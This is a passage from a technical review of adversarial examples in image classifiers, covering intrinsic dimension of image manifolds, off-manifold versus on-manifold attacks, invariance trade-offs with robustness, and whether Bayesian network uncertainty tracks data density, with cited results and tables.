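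The few estimates of intrinsic dimension for real images vary widely. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, compared with Pope and colleagues' 7 to 13 for the whole dataset. The diffusion-based estimates come from the normal bundle method, which counts the independent directions in which a model pushes noisy copies of an image back towards the manifold, and subtracts this count from the number of pixels.

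This method can fail badly in larger spaces. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested it on artificial curved manifolds of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, the size of CIFAR-10 images. Its average error was 2,986 dimensions, close to the worst possible. FLIPD, which *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) recommends as a relative measure of complexity, was off by 1,241. Small errors in the diffusion model add up over thousands of off-manifold directions and outweigh the contribution from the manifold.

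Osada's own method had an average error of about 5. It counts only the directions in which the log density has little curvature, because the curvature is close to zero along the manifold and large in directions off it. Osada also used the method to rank real photographs, and those with plain backgrounds ranked low while those with dense textures ranked high. The absolute values can't be checked because the true values for photographs are unknown, and Osada leaves open whether trained diffusion models reproduce the right curvature for complex real data.

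There is good evidence that the images in a dataset vary mostly in far fewer directions than each image has pixel values. The number of directions is much less certain for full-size photographs.

### One manifold or several

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for images. For example, a handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, which roughly correspond to classes.

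Brown and colleagues tested whether image classes lie on separate manifolds by training generators that turn random numbers into images through a continuous function. Such a function cannot split a connected set of random numbers into separate pieces, so a single generator must produce some images in the gaps between classes. Training one generator per class avoids this. They gave both approaches the same total computation and scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better results.

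| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |

The random groups are a control for whether the extra parameters alone explain the improvement. The extra parameters do not explain it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN the random groups scored best, and the difference between one generator and one per class was smaller than the standard errors. On CIFAR-100 the class-based generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. Even the favourable results may arise because a single class is easier to model than a mixture, whether or not there are gaps between classes.

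Brown and colleagues also estimated the dimension of each class with the neighbour-based method, and the estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. The diffusion-based estimates for the digits 1 and 9 also suggest that classes differ, although none of these estimators is reliable enough to show by how much. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) doesn't use class labels to set the number of manifolds. It plots a histogram of the dimension estimates for individual images and counts the peaks. Its theory assumes the exact slope of the log density, which a trained diffusion model only approximates.

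Separate manifolds for each class would help a defence, because any path from one class to another would cross a gap where networks could disagree. But some classes may not have gaps between them. People sometimes write digits that are halfway between a 4 and a 9, so the boundary between these classes may run across the manifold, and a small change along the manifold could then move a digit across it.

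### Random noise also leaves the manifold

Take 40 manifold dimensions among 150,528 pixel values as illustrative figures. Near a given photograph, one can choose axes so that the first 40 point along the manifold and the remaining 150,488 point off it. A perturbation in a random direction has the same expected squared length on every axis, so the expected share along the manifold is

40/150,528 ≈ 0.00027, or about 0.03%.

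If every pixel value moves up or down by one intensity step at random, the whole change has a length of about 1.5, but the part along the manifold has a length of only about 0.025. The manifold's dimension is uncertain, but even if it were 4,000, a random perturbation would still have 97% of its squared length off the manifold.

Being off the manifold therefore does not distinguish attacks from harmless noise such as sensor grain. Low density did not distinguish them either in Song and colleagues' experiment. A defence that measures only distance from the manifold will either reject noisy photographs or accept adversarial perturbations of the same length as the noise.

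A test of the off-manifold view needs to compare how much of an attack lies along the manifold with how much of a random perturbation of the same length does. Suppose 3% of an attack's squared length lies along the manifold, more than 100 times the share for random noise. Although the attack is 97% off-manifold, this would suggest that it uses directions in which natural images vary.

The calculation treats the manifold as flat over the length of the perturbation. How far this holds depends on the manifold's reach, which Farghly and colleagues use in their proofs. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. For a sphere, the reach is the radius, since the centre is equally close to every point on the surface. If a perturbation takes an image further from the manifold than the reach, there may be no unique way to divide the change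 into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

### Boundaries that run close to the manifold

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin explain how a classifier can be accurate on natural images and still be easy to fool. Its decision boundary may separate the classes correctly but lie at a small angle to the manifold, so it passes close to the images.

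For example, suppose images have two coordinates, u and v. The classes lie at u = −1 and u = 1, and every natural image has v = 0. A classifier that uses the sign of u + 100v labels all natural images correctly, but changing v by slightly more than 0.01 can change the label, even though the classes are 2 apart. This case is favourable for a Bayesian defence because the data do not determine the weight on v, as with MNIST's black corner pixels, so plausible networks can disagree about the changed image.

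Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel developed a related account in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). In their view, training first brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that each training image is on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

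They tested this by restricting attacks to directions along or off an estimated manifold. Off-manifold attacks needed perturbations about as short as those of unrestricted attacks, while on-manifold attacks needed much longer ones. This fits their account, but we would expect a similar pattern from the number of dimensions alone. If a classifier is locally linear and its slope points in a random direction, restricting an attack to a manifold with 40 of the 150,528 dimensions makes the shortest successful perturbation √(150,528/40) ≈ 61 times as long. Restricting it to off-manifold directions makes the perturbation only about 0.01% longer.

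The size of the difference is therefore more informative than its sign. If on-manifold attacks needed perturbations only six times as long as unrestricted attacks do, about 3% of the slope's squared length would lie along the manifold, roughly 100 times the share expected for a random direction. The appropriate control is an attack restricted to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the manifold.

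An artificial dataset avoids the problem of estimating the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele generated images of letters in many typefaces and applied known transformations such as rotation and scaling. This procedure defines the manifold, so they could measure how far an attack moved an image from it. Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold, and the same was true for handwritten characters, where they used a manifold learned by a generative model.

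This is strong evidence that attacks leave the manifold, but weaker evidence that they succeed because they leave it. Pope and colleagues estimate that letter datasets built this way have 6 to 9 dimensions when all the transformations are included. If so, random noise in a 28 × 28 image would also have about 99% of its squared length off the manifold.

Recent work on attacks still relies on the off-manifold view. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that standard attacks drift away from the manifold and so exploit peculiarities of one network. They try to keep attacks closer to the manifold with operations such as resizing, reducing colour depth and denoising with a diffusion model. The resulting attacks more often fool networks they were not designed to attack. This improvement is indirect evidence for their explanation, because resizing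 suppresses fine detail whether or not that detail is off-manifold.

If they are right, networks that differ away from the manifold would disagree about ordinary attacks, as an uncertainty-based defence requires. But an attacker could stay closer to the manifold and find errors that the networks share.

### Errors on the manifold

A classifier that mislabels a natural photograph makes an on-manifold error without any attack. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) calls such photographs natural adversarial samples. Its example is a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea and fails to recognise one lying on sand. The important question for a defence is whether a small change can turn a correctly labelled image into a mislabelled one that is still on the manifold.

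Gilmer and colleagues found errors of this kind on the concentric spheres. Their network had trained on 50 million points and correctly labelled 10 million random test points from each sphere, but an attack that could only move points along their own sphere still found errors. A rotation-invariant classifier could avoid these errors, but even a perfect density model could not detect them, because density is the same everywhere on a sphere.

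They also proved that in a space with many dimensions, points are typically close to an error even when the error rate is low. On a sphere, the errors are furthest from typical points if they all lie in a single round cap. Suppose the error rate on the inner sphere is 3 in 10 million, about the highest rate consistent with getting 10 million test points right and none wrong. Even if those errors form a single cap, at least half of all points are within about 0.22 of an error, which is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. Increasing that distance from 0.22 to 0.3 requires an error rate below about one in 100 billion.

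This argument depends heavily on intrinsic dimension. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional manifold. On a 40-dimensional sphere with the same radius and error rate, the corresponding distance is about 0.74, roughly half the typical distance between two random points.

Attacks on photographs cover much shorter distances. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated 224 × 224 photographs are about 137 apart. Changing every value by 4 intensity steps, a common limit for attacks on ImageNet, moves a photograph by about 6, or 4% of that distance. On a 40-dimensional sphere, the error rate must be about a third before the geometric argument guarantees that at least half of all points have an error this close. The comparison is rough, because photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. But it suggests that the result for the spheres has little relevance to small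 perturbations of photographs if the intrinsic dimension of photographs is about 40, and much more if it is in the thousands.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for on-manifold errors by changing the numbers from which a generative model produces an image, or the known transformations in the letter dataset, until the classifier made a mistake. They found such errors. More training data made them rarer but gave no comparable protection against ordinary attacks. Training on the errors improved ordinary test accuracy. They conclude that robustness to on-manifold changes is essentially the same thing as generalisation.

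However, a small change in the model's hidden numbers can cause a large change in the pixels. Shifting a black letter on a white background by one pixel changes some values along its edges from 0 to 1, well beyond the usual limit on pixel changes. The experiment therefore shows that classifiers make on-manifold errors on images whose hidden numbers are close to those of correctly labelled images, but it does not show how many of these errors an attacker could reach within such a limit.

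Researchers have used diffusion models to extend the search to more varied photographs. In a simple version, the diffusion model keeps the image natural while the target classifier's gradient pushes it towards a wrong label. Collins and colleagues point out that this often produces an ordinary attack, an image that differs from a natural one only by an imperceptible pattern. To avoid this, they average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens such patterns. They also guide generation towards the overlap between the true class and the wrong one, so that the image contains visible features of both.

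They report that the resulting images fool the target classifier about as often as those from other leading methods and transfer much better to other classifiers. By FID, the images are also closer to the real photographs that classifiers get wrong. This is good evidence that different classifiers share errors on natural-looking images, but weaker evidence that these images are on the manifold. FID compares collections of images rather than testing individual ones, and the added guidance moves generation away from the distribution that the diffusion model learned. The method also does not limit the size of the change, so it does not test small perturbations.

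### Features that predict labels

Ilyas and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that natural images contain patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. An attack changes these patterns, and a network that relies on them changes its answer.

Their main experiment worked as follows.

1. They took CIFAR-10 training images and chose a random target class for each.
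2. They perturbed each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that a trained network assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the image with the target class. To a person, nearly all the labels now looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so training images that looked like one class were always labelled as the next. A network trained on these images was still 43.7% accurate on ordinary images.

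This result is a problem for the strict off-manifold view, which holds that perturbations change images only in directions in which natural images never vary. If that were true, whatever the new network learned from the perturbations would be useless on natural test images. At least part of each perturbation must therefore lie in directions in which natural images do vary. The experiment does not measure how large this part is.

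The perturbed image can nevertheless be off the manifold. Suppose that in natural images, an animal's shape and fine texture both have the value 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The manifold is then part of the diagonal line on which shape equals texture. Changing only a dog's texture to −1 gives a combination that never occurs naturally, so the image is off the manifold. But half of the squared length of the change is along the diagonal, and texture predicts the label perfectly in natural images.

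Whether a Bayesian network detects this conflict depends on which features the sampled networks use. They will disagree about the altered dog if some rely on shape and others on texture, but if all of them prefer texture, perhaps because it is easier to learn, they will confidently call it a cat. The features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are also a natural explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks, since separate networks can learn the same predictive pattern. Shared errors are therefore a more serious problem for the defence than arbitrary differences between networks away from the data.

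### Results that would decide the question

For a large dataset of natural photographs such as ImageNet, four results would do most to settle where attacks go and whether it matters:

- **A check of the estimated manifold against real changes.** Small differences between successive video frames should lie mostly along the estimated manifold, apart from camera noise. If the estimated directions capture such changes no better than they capture random noise, they are not suitable for classifying attacks.
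- **The on-manifold share of attacks, compared with random noise of the same length.** The comparison should cover several estimators and measurement scales, because the estimated dimension depends so strongly on both. A share close to that of random noise would support the off-manifold view, and a much larger one would support the view that attacks change predictive features.
- **The effect of removing each part of an attack.** Researchers could delete the on-manifold part of each perturbation, restore its original length and test it again. Deleting a random set of directions of the same size would provide the control. If the attacks still worked after losing the on-manifold part, but became much weaker when only that part remained, this would show that they depend on leaving the manifold.
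- **A direct search for on-manifold errors within the pixel limit.** The search should start from correctly labelled photographs and keep only changes that people agree leave the label the same. If it succeeds for a substantial share of photographs, a defence cannot stop these attacks by raising uncertainty off the manifold. If strong searches keep failing, the off-manifold assumption becomes much more credible, although a failed search never proves that no such errors exist.

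## Are image data invariant, and are the networks?

Gal and Smith's theorem requires a model to be invariant to every transformation that leaves labels unchanged. Shifts, small rotations, mirror images and slight local deformations can each change some labels, although people usually assume they don't. Most of them can also change how probable an image is.

| Transformation | Example of a changed label | Why the density can change |
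|---|---|---|
| Shift | The object leaves the frame | Photographers centre their subjects |
| Small rotation | A vertical bar becomes a slash | People hold cameras level |
| Half-turn | A 6 becomes a 9 | Upside-down photographs are rare |
| Mirror image | A b becomes a d | Writing comes out backwards |
| Local deformation | A 4 with its top closed becomes a 9 | Straight edges of buildings become wavy |

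Mirroring an image can preserve its label without preserving its density, or the reverse. A mirrored photograph of a street still shows a street, but its density is much lower because the shop signs read backwards, which almost never happens in ordinary photographs. In many typefaces a mirrored b is a d, so the label changes, but the density stays roughly the same because both letters are common.

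Shifting an image leaves an empty strip that has to be filled. When a camera turns slightly to one side, new scenery comes into view, so the old image alone does not determine the new one. Mathematical work often uses circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. These are easier to analyse, but they usually leave a visible seam in a photograph.

### Testing whether a dataset has a symmetry

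*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a transformation changes data density by training a network to detect the transformation.

1. Split the dataset in half and apply a random transformation from the chosen set to every image in one half.
2. Train a network to tell which half an image comes from.
3. Measure its accuracy on new images.

If the transformations do not affect density, the original and transformed halves have the same distribution, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart stays around 50%. If instead every original image is upright and the transformations are random quarter-turns, a quarter of the transformed images remain upright. No classifier can distinguish these from the originals, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5%.

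On MNIST, the network reached 86.9%. Handwritten digits therefore violate density invariance under quarter-turns almost as strongly as possible.

In the same experiments, a network trained on upright digits was 98.8% accurate on upright test digits but only 40.7% accurate on randomly turned ones. Some of these errors are unavoidable because a turned 6 can look like a 9, but sixes and nines make up only about a fifth of the digits. High accuracy on an ordinary test set, such as the MNIST accuracy that Gal and Smith cite, therefore does not show that a network is invariant to quarter-turns.

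The symmetry test can also miss asymmetries. If a tenth of the photographs in a collection contain legible writing and mirroring is undetectable in the rest, even the best possible classifier would be only 52.5% accurate, although mirroring drastically changes the density of every photograph with writing. Low accuracy may also mean that the network was too weak to find a difference. In 2023, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy proposed a test that compares the two distributions with a kernel, but Lawrence and colleagues object that the choice of kernel is not always clear.

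When the data density is not invariant, an invariant model can perform worse even if the labels are invariant. ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional digital objects in 40 categories, such as chairs and aeroplanes, mostly in a standard orientation. Training with random rotations reduced accuracy on the original test objects from 78.1% to 62.0%. Rotating a chair does not change its label, but its orientation in the dataset is a clue to its category that a rotation-invariant model cannot use. A rotation-invariant defence might therefore have to reject more objects in the standard orientation, which make up most of its inputs.

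### Three routes to invariance

A model can acquire an invariance from its architecture, from data augmentation or from variation already present in its training data.

Convolutional networks are the standard example of building invariance into a network's architecture. They apply the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the filter's output by the same amount. Global pooling adds up this output over all positions, giving the same total wherever the object is. For rotations, a network can use rotated copies of each filter, average its predictions over rotated copies of the image, or first rotate every image to a standard orientation.

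Most convolutional networks lose exact shift invariance because they skip positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of two, for example, keeps only every second value. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, use a one-dimensional example to show why blurring before the stride only partly solves the problem.

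- A single spike blurs to 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0. The same spike one place to the left blurs to 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0.
- Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the total is still invariant.
- A unit that responds only to values above 5 then gives zero everywhere for the original spike but not for the shifted one.

One network in their study has strides that multiply to 60. They therefore expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

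Data augmentation adds randomly transformed copies of the training images and keeps their labels. It works with any architecture, but it trains the network to be invariant to a transformation only on the training images, and this invariance may not generalise to other images. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for every possible image, from partial invariance, which holds only for images similar to those in the training set.

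A network can also learn an invariance without deliberate augmentation if objects in its training data already vary in the corresponding way. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) attributes invariance to such variation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that convolutional networks lack shift invariance by default but can learn it.

### How far trained networks fall short

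Azulay and Weiss shifted each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and counted how often a network's top label changed. When the photographs were cropped as in training, the label changed for 5% to 14% of them across three standard architectures. When they were shrunk and placed on a black background, it changed for 11% to 29%.

These figures do not account for confidence, which matters for a defence that can withhold labels. In the network with the 29% figure, the probability of the original top label changed by 0.093 on average. For a network to switch between two labels and give each a probability above 90%, the probability of the original label must drop by more than 0.8, so at most 12% of the photographs can have changed in this way. In the other label changes, the network's confidence was not above 90% both before and after the shift, so a defence with that threshold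 would have withheld at least one of the two labels.

A network's sensitivity depended strongly on the photograph. The label almost never changed for photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Azulay and Weiss attribute this sensitivity to photographers' habits. For instance, nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face, so a network can fit them without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

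They also found that one network's confidence in an image predicted how stable other networks were when the image shifted, though less well than typicality did. This somewhat supports Gal and Smith's view that a missing invariance mainly reduces coverage, because networks tend to be less confident where their invariance fails. But an attacker can look for exceptions to this tendency.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for the worst transformation of each image by trying 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the image's width and height.

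| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst combination found | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Worst combination, after training with random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst combination, after training on the worst of ten random transformations | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

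The high MNIST accuracies after retraining suggest that these transformations rarely destroy the information needed to recognise a digit, so the original network's failures were mostly real errors. On ImageNet, ordinary augmentation hardly improved worst-case accuracy and reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs to 66%. Following the gradient, the usual way to attack a network, to find the worst transformation reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 63%, while exhaustive search reduced it to 2.8%. A defence that resists gradient attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to simple rotations.

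A slightly tilted photograph is still on the image manifold, so raising uncertainty off the manifold does not stop attacks that tilt the image slightly. The model must either be invariant to small tilts or be uncertain enough about tilted photographs to reject them.

Training can make networks less sensitive to image transformations. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) encouraged networks to give the same prediction for an image and its worst-case transformed copy. This reduced the relative error on transformed CIFAR-10 images by 20% for the same amount of computation, and worked better than networks with the symmetry built in. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally vary in orientation, the training also improved accuracy on ordinary images.

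Attempts to make networks shift-invariant by changing their architecture have had mixed results. Azulay and Weiss tested networks that blur before each stride, and a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label of about 15% of shrunken photographs. Removing all strides made a CIFAR-10 network exactly shift-invariant at about 80% accuracy, but this takes too much computation for large images. According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic image transformations.

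### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be invariant to changes that alter the correct label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, which keeps all the information in an image. A few of its final values determine the label, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the label-determining values from one image with the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

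The new picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, where the network was about as accurate as common alternatives. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for a conventional ImageNet network.

If the first image gets a confident label, so does the new picture, so a threshold on one network's confidence cannot separate them. Disagreement between several networks might separate them, because networks can ignore different information and the new picture matches the first image's outputs on only one of them. An attacker could respond by making a picture that matches the outputs of several networks at once.

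Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. They instead train a second classifier to predict the label from the values the main network ignores, while training the main network to make this impossible. Information about the class then has to go into the values that determine the main network's prediction.

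Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the same kind of failure within a size limit. They define an invariance adversarial example as a changed input x′ for which

- the distance from the correctly classified original x is at most ε;
- people give x′ a different label from x;
- the model gives both the same label.

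Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example requires the model to change its answer. If a few altered pixels turn a 3 into a 5 and the model still confidently answers 3, the definition excludes the case, and the mistake is not an error under their theorem.

To create such examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found the most similar image of another class, aligned it with the original by small shifts and rotations, and copied over as much of the difference as the limit allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an example counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

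With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of the digits and hand editing for 88%. One network tested on the changed digits had a mathematical guarantee that at least 87% of test images keep their correct label under any change of this size. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically changed digits, but its labels matched people's for only 63% of them. Its labels matched people's for 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the label it preserved was wrong whenever the change had turned one digit into another.

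Networks trained to resist larger pixel changes agreed less often with people on these examples. When pixel changes were limited to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the successful examples, while a network trained against attacks of that size gave it for none. This comparison used only about 21 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern with other limits and defences.

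The underlying problem is that pixel distance does not match difference in meaning. Replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that ignores all changes of this size must miss the pineapple, but one that ignores only smaller changes may be fooled by imperceptible ones. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classification itself, because it would allow perfect nearest-neighbour classification.

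Experiments on photographs mostly use smaller limits, at which this conflict should be less common. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 intensity steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 25 to 32 steps that can alter what people see. On ImageNet, however, they cite a pattern of 16 steps that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

Training a network to be invariant to rotations and shifts can make it less excessively invariant to pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the pixel attack, and these networks agreed with people more often. MNIST digits are so uniform that crude features, such as the number of bright pixels, help predict the class even under large pixel changes. Rotating and shifting the digits makes some of these features less reliable. But when the pixel attacks in training were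 large, the networks trained this way still did worse than an undefended one.

### Invariance and the distance to the boundary

An invariance that is correct for every label can still make small perturbations more effective. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two images. In each, every pixel is 0 except one, which is +1 in the first image and −1 in the second.

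A linear classifier that uses position can check the pixel's sign. The attacker then has to change that pixel from +1 to 0, a distance of 1, to reach the decision boundary.

A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixel values. For an image with n pixels, the attacker can reduce the sum from 1 to 0 by subtracting 1/n from each pixel. The length of this change is

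√(n × (1/n)²) = 1/√n.

For an image the size of an MNIST digit, n is 784 and the distance is about 0.036, or 28 times shorter than before.

This example also defeats uncertainty-based rejection. Subtracting 2/784 from every pixel, a change of length 0.071, lowers the pixel sum to −1, the same as in the second training image. Every shift-invariant linear classifier then gives these two images the same output. If we sample many such classifiers, they disagree no more on the changed image than on the training data, so the attacker gets a confident wrong label.

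Linearity causes most of the loss. Suppose a classifier stores every shifted copy of both images and gives each input the label of the nearest copy. It treats all copies of an image alike. Copies from opposite classes are closest when their non-zero pixels are in different places, and they are then √2 apart. The boundary is therefore at least √2/2 (about 0.71) from every stored image, so shift invariance alone need not reduce the distance below that.

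Real networks can nevertheless behave like the linear classifier. Singla and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a very wide two-layer convolutional network with global pooling has the same boundary in this example. Ordinary trained convolutional networks also had adversarial examples at a distance of about 1/√n, compared with about 1 for networks without convolution.

They then varied shift invariance on MNIST while keeping the network otherwise similar. Padding an image with blank or repeated space lets a filter slide further across it. Predictions stayed the same under a random shift 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with the most padding, which repeated the image's edges in a circle. The more invariant networks were less robust to pixel attacks.

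Comparisons between larger networks also linked lower shift invariance to greater robustness, but they are weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other respects. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifted copies of the same photograph the same label 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was the most robust of them. But AlexNet is also much older and simpler than most of the others.

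Whether shift invariance hurts robustness depends on the data. Singla and colleagues created two artificial datasets with 2,000 values per input. Each class consisted of random vectors at right angles to each other in the first dataset, and of sine and cosine waves of particular frequencies in the second. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example when each class had 50 vectors.

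| Data | Network without shift invariance | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random vector produces copies that point in many new directions, and the invariant network must give them all the same label. By contrast, a shifted wave is only another mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the classes remain well separated. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the added copies bring the classes closer to a linear boundary. Photographs probably fall between the two datasets, since their edges and textures consist of many frequencies.

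### Trading rotation invariance against pixel robustness

Rotation invariance appears to involve a similar trade-off. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks with random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, up to 180 degrees either way. As the range widened, predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel attacks. Conversely, training against larger pixel attacks made networks less stable under random rotations and shifts. They tested ordinary convolutional networks and ones designed to handle rotation, on datasets from MNIST to a small version of ImageNet.

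They also prove a trade-off for an artificial problem. One feature indicates the correct class with probability p, and neither rotation nor a small attack affects it. Many weak features together indicate the class more reliably, but rotation rearranges them and a small attack can reverse them. If a is the accuracy under attack and s the accuracy under random rotation, then

a + s(1 − p)/p ≤ 1.

A classifier that uses only the stable feature can have both accuracies equal to p, but no classifier can have both above p. The theorem is therefore restrictive only if the stable feature is unreliable. If p = 0.6, at least one accuracy must be 60% or lower, but if p = 0.99, both can be 99%. How restrictive the theorem is for photographs depends on whether shape or some other stable feature is enough to determine the class, which the theorem does not address.

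Invariance can conflict with adversarial robustness because a network trained to be invariant has to rely on different features, which may be easier to attack. Exact invariance does not itself create this conflict. Quarter-turns, mirror images and circular shifts only rearrange pixel values, so any attack on an image has a counterpart of the same size on the transformed copy. Kamath and colleagues point out that an exactly invariant classifier is therefore just as easy to fool on transformed images as on the originals.

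Measurements by Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the trade-off varies by dataset. On MNIST, a network trained against pixel attacks kept 89% of its original accuracy under random rotations and shifts, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against pixel attacks kept more, 73% compared with 66%. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to rotations and shifts as largely independent. However, they rotated images by at most 30 degrees and measured accuracy, whereas Kamath and colleagues tested much wider ranges and counted unchanged predictions.

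Training can reduce the trade-off between spatial robustness and robustness to pixel changes. Kamath and colleagues found that a network trained for one and then the other lost the first while learning the second. They got a better balance by applying pixel attacks to randomly transformed images during training and gradually making both the attacks and the transformations harder. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also treats the two kinds of robustness as goals to balance.

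## Does uncertainty follow density in trained networks?

Researchers can test whether uncertainty rises where data are scarce only if they know the data's density, and nobody knows the true density of photographs. Gal and Smith therefore made a set of digit images whose density they could calculate. Most other direct measurements use very simple data or an estimated density.

### Digits with a known density

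They built their dataset, Manifold MNIST, in three steps.

1. They trained a variational autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers, which makes every digit a point on a flat map.
2. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4 and put a small Gaussian bump on each. The bumps together define the density everywhere on the map.
3. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded each one into an image. These images were the training set.

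The decoder can turn any point on the map into an image. Points in dense areas give normal digits, points between the classes give blends, and distant points give meaningless shapes. All these images lie on a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space.

A perturbed image is usually off this surface, so it has no position on the map. To estimate its density, Gal and Smith drew points z₁, …, z_T from the map and averaged the probability that the decoder would produce the image from each:

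p(x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(x|zₜ)

For unperturbed test images, this estimate correlated strongly with the density on the map.

Gal and Smith then attacked an ordinary network with the fast gradient sign method. The density fell as the images became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals. The off-manifold view predicts this, but random noise should lower the density too, because about 99.7% of its squared length lies in directions that leave a two-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions. Gal and Smith did not plot noise for comparison.

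### Uncertainty of a network sampled with HMC

Gal and Smith used HMC to sample a small convolutional network trained on these digits. They decoded an evenly spaced grid of points from the map and computed the mutual information for each image. It was low near the training data and high elsewhere. They call its correlation with log density strong but give no coefficient. This is the clearest direct evidence that a trained network's uncertainty can follow density.

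Uncertainty cannot track density equally closely at every distance from the data. Mutual information over three classes is at most 1.58 bits, while log density keeps falling with distance. For a single Gaussian bump, log density is 12.5 lower at five standard deviations than at the centre, and 50 lower at ten. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the contrast between areas with data and areas without, although a defence needs to do little more than distinguish the two.

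A bigger limitation is that every image on the grid lies on the decoder's surface. The correlation therefore shows how uncertainty differs between common digits and rare or meaningless ones on that surface, but not how fast uncertainty rises when a perturbation moves an image off the surface.

Their attack experiment comes closer to measuring this. They used the momentum iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient step and combines the directions from successive steps. They sampled a new network from the posterior at each step, so the attack worked against the average rather than one fixed set of networks. The table shows how often the label changed.

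| Largest change per pixel | HMC network, attack | HMC network, random noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

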